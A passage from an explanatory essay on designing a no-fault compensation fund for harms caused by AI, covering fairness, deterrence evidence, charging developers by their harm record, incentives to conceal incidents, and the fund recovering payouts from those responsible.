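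A fund only for AI harms could also be unfair to other victims. A family fooled by a human impressionist loses just as much as one fooled by a machine, but the fund would pay only the second. New Zealand avoids much of this problem by covering nearly all accidental injuries, whatever their cause, though its scheme does not cover money lost to fraud. The best argument for a separate AI fund is that AI companies profit from the risk and can pay for it.

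The evidence on whether no-fault schemes deter harm is mixed. The economists Michael Moore and Kip Viscusi estimated around 1990 that deaths at work would be at least a fifth higher without workers' compensation. Alma Cohen and Rajeev Dehejia found that no-fault car insurance, under which each driver's own insurer pays, led to more road deaths, but a study by David Loughran at the research institute RAND found no such effect. Workers' compensation may deter accidents better because larger employers pay higher premiums if their workers have more accidents, so they still bear the cost even when fault isn't considered.

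### Charging those who cause the harm

An AI fund could copy this by charging each developer according to its record. Suppose ten developers of equal size pay for a fund that costs $50 million a year. One causes $14 million of the harm and the other nine cause $4 million each. A safeguard costing $3 million would reduce the harm caused by the worst developer to $4 million.

If all ten developers pay the same, the safeguard cuts that developer's bill from $5 million to $4 million, so it isn't worth buying. If each pays for the harm it causes, that developer saves $10 million and will buy the safeguard.

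But charging developers by their record gives them a reason not to find out what their systems have done, which is also Ramakrishnan's objection to liability. A discount for reporting incidents might not be enough. Suppose a developer pays half the cost of any incident it reports, and the full cost of any it hides that outsiders trace to it. If outsiders trace only one hidden incident in ten, reporting a $10 million incident costs $5 million, while hiding it costs an average of $1 million. For reporting to be cheaper, the fund would have to charge more than $50 million for a hidden incident that was traced. Outside inspectors would probably work better than a penalty that large.

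The fund could also pay the victim first and then seek repayment from whoever was responsible. The oil spill fund does this when a polluter can't or won't pay, and Haykel suggests it as a model for AI. The victim gets money quickly, and the polluter still has a reason to prevent the next spill. A fund can also afford to sue over a thousand losses of $5,400 each, when no single victim could afford to sue over one. If nobody can find the scammer, or no company was at fault, the developers' contributions would cover the loss.

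If the fund merely takes over the victim's rights, a defendant can still argue that the victim was careless. For the electronics shop, that might be fair. The shop would keep its $100,000, and the fund would recover $20,000 less because of the missing backups. But if a woman had accepted payment over a fake nude, the company's lawyers could still go through her old posts for evidence of carelessness. Legislators could prevent this by giving the fund its own right to recover what it paid her and barring any defence based on her conduct.
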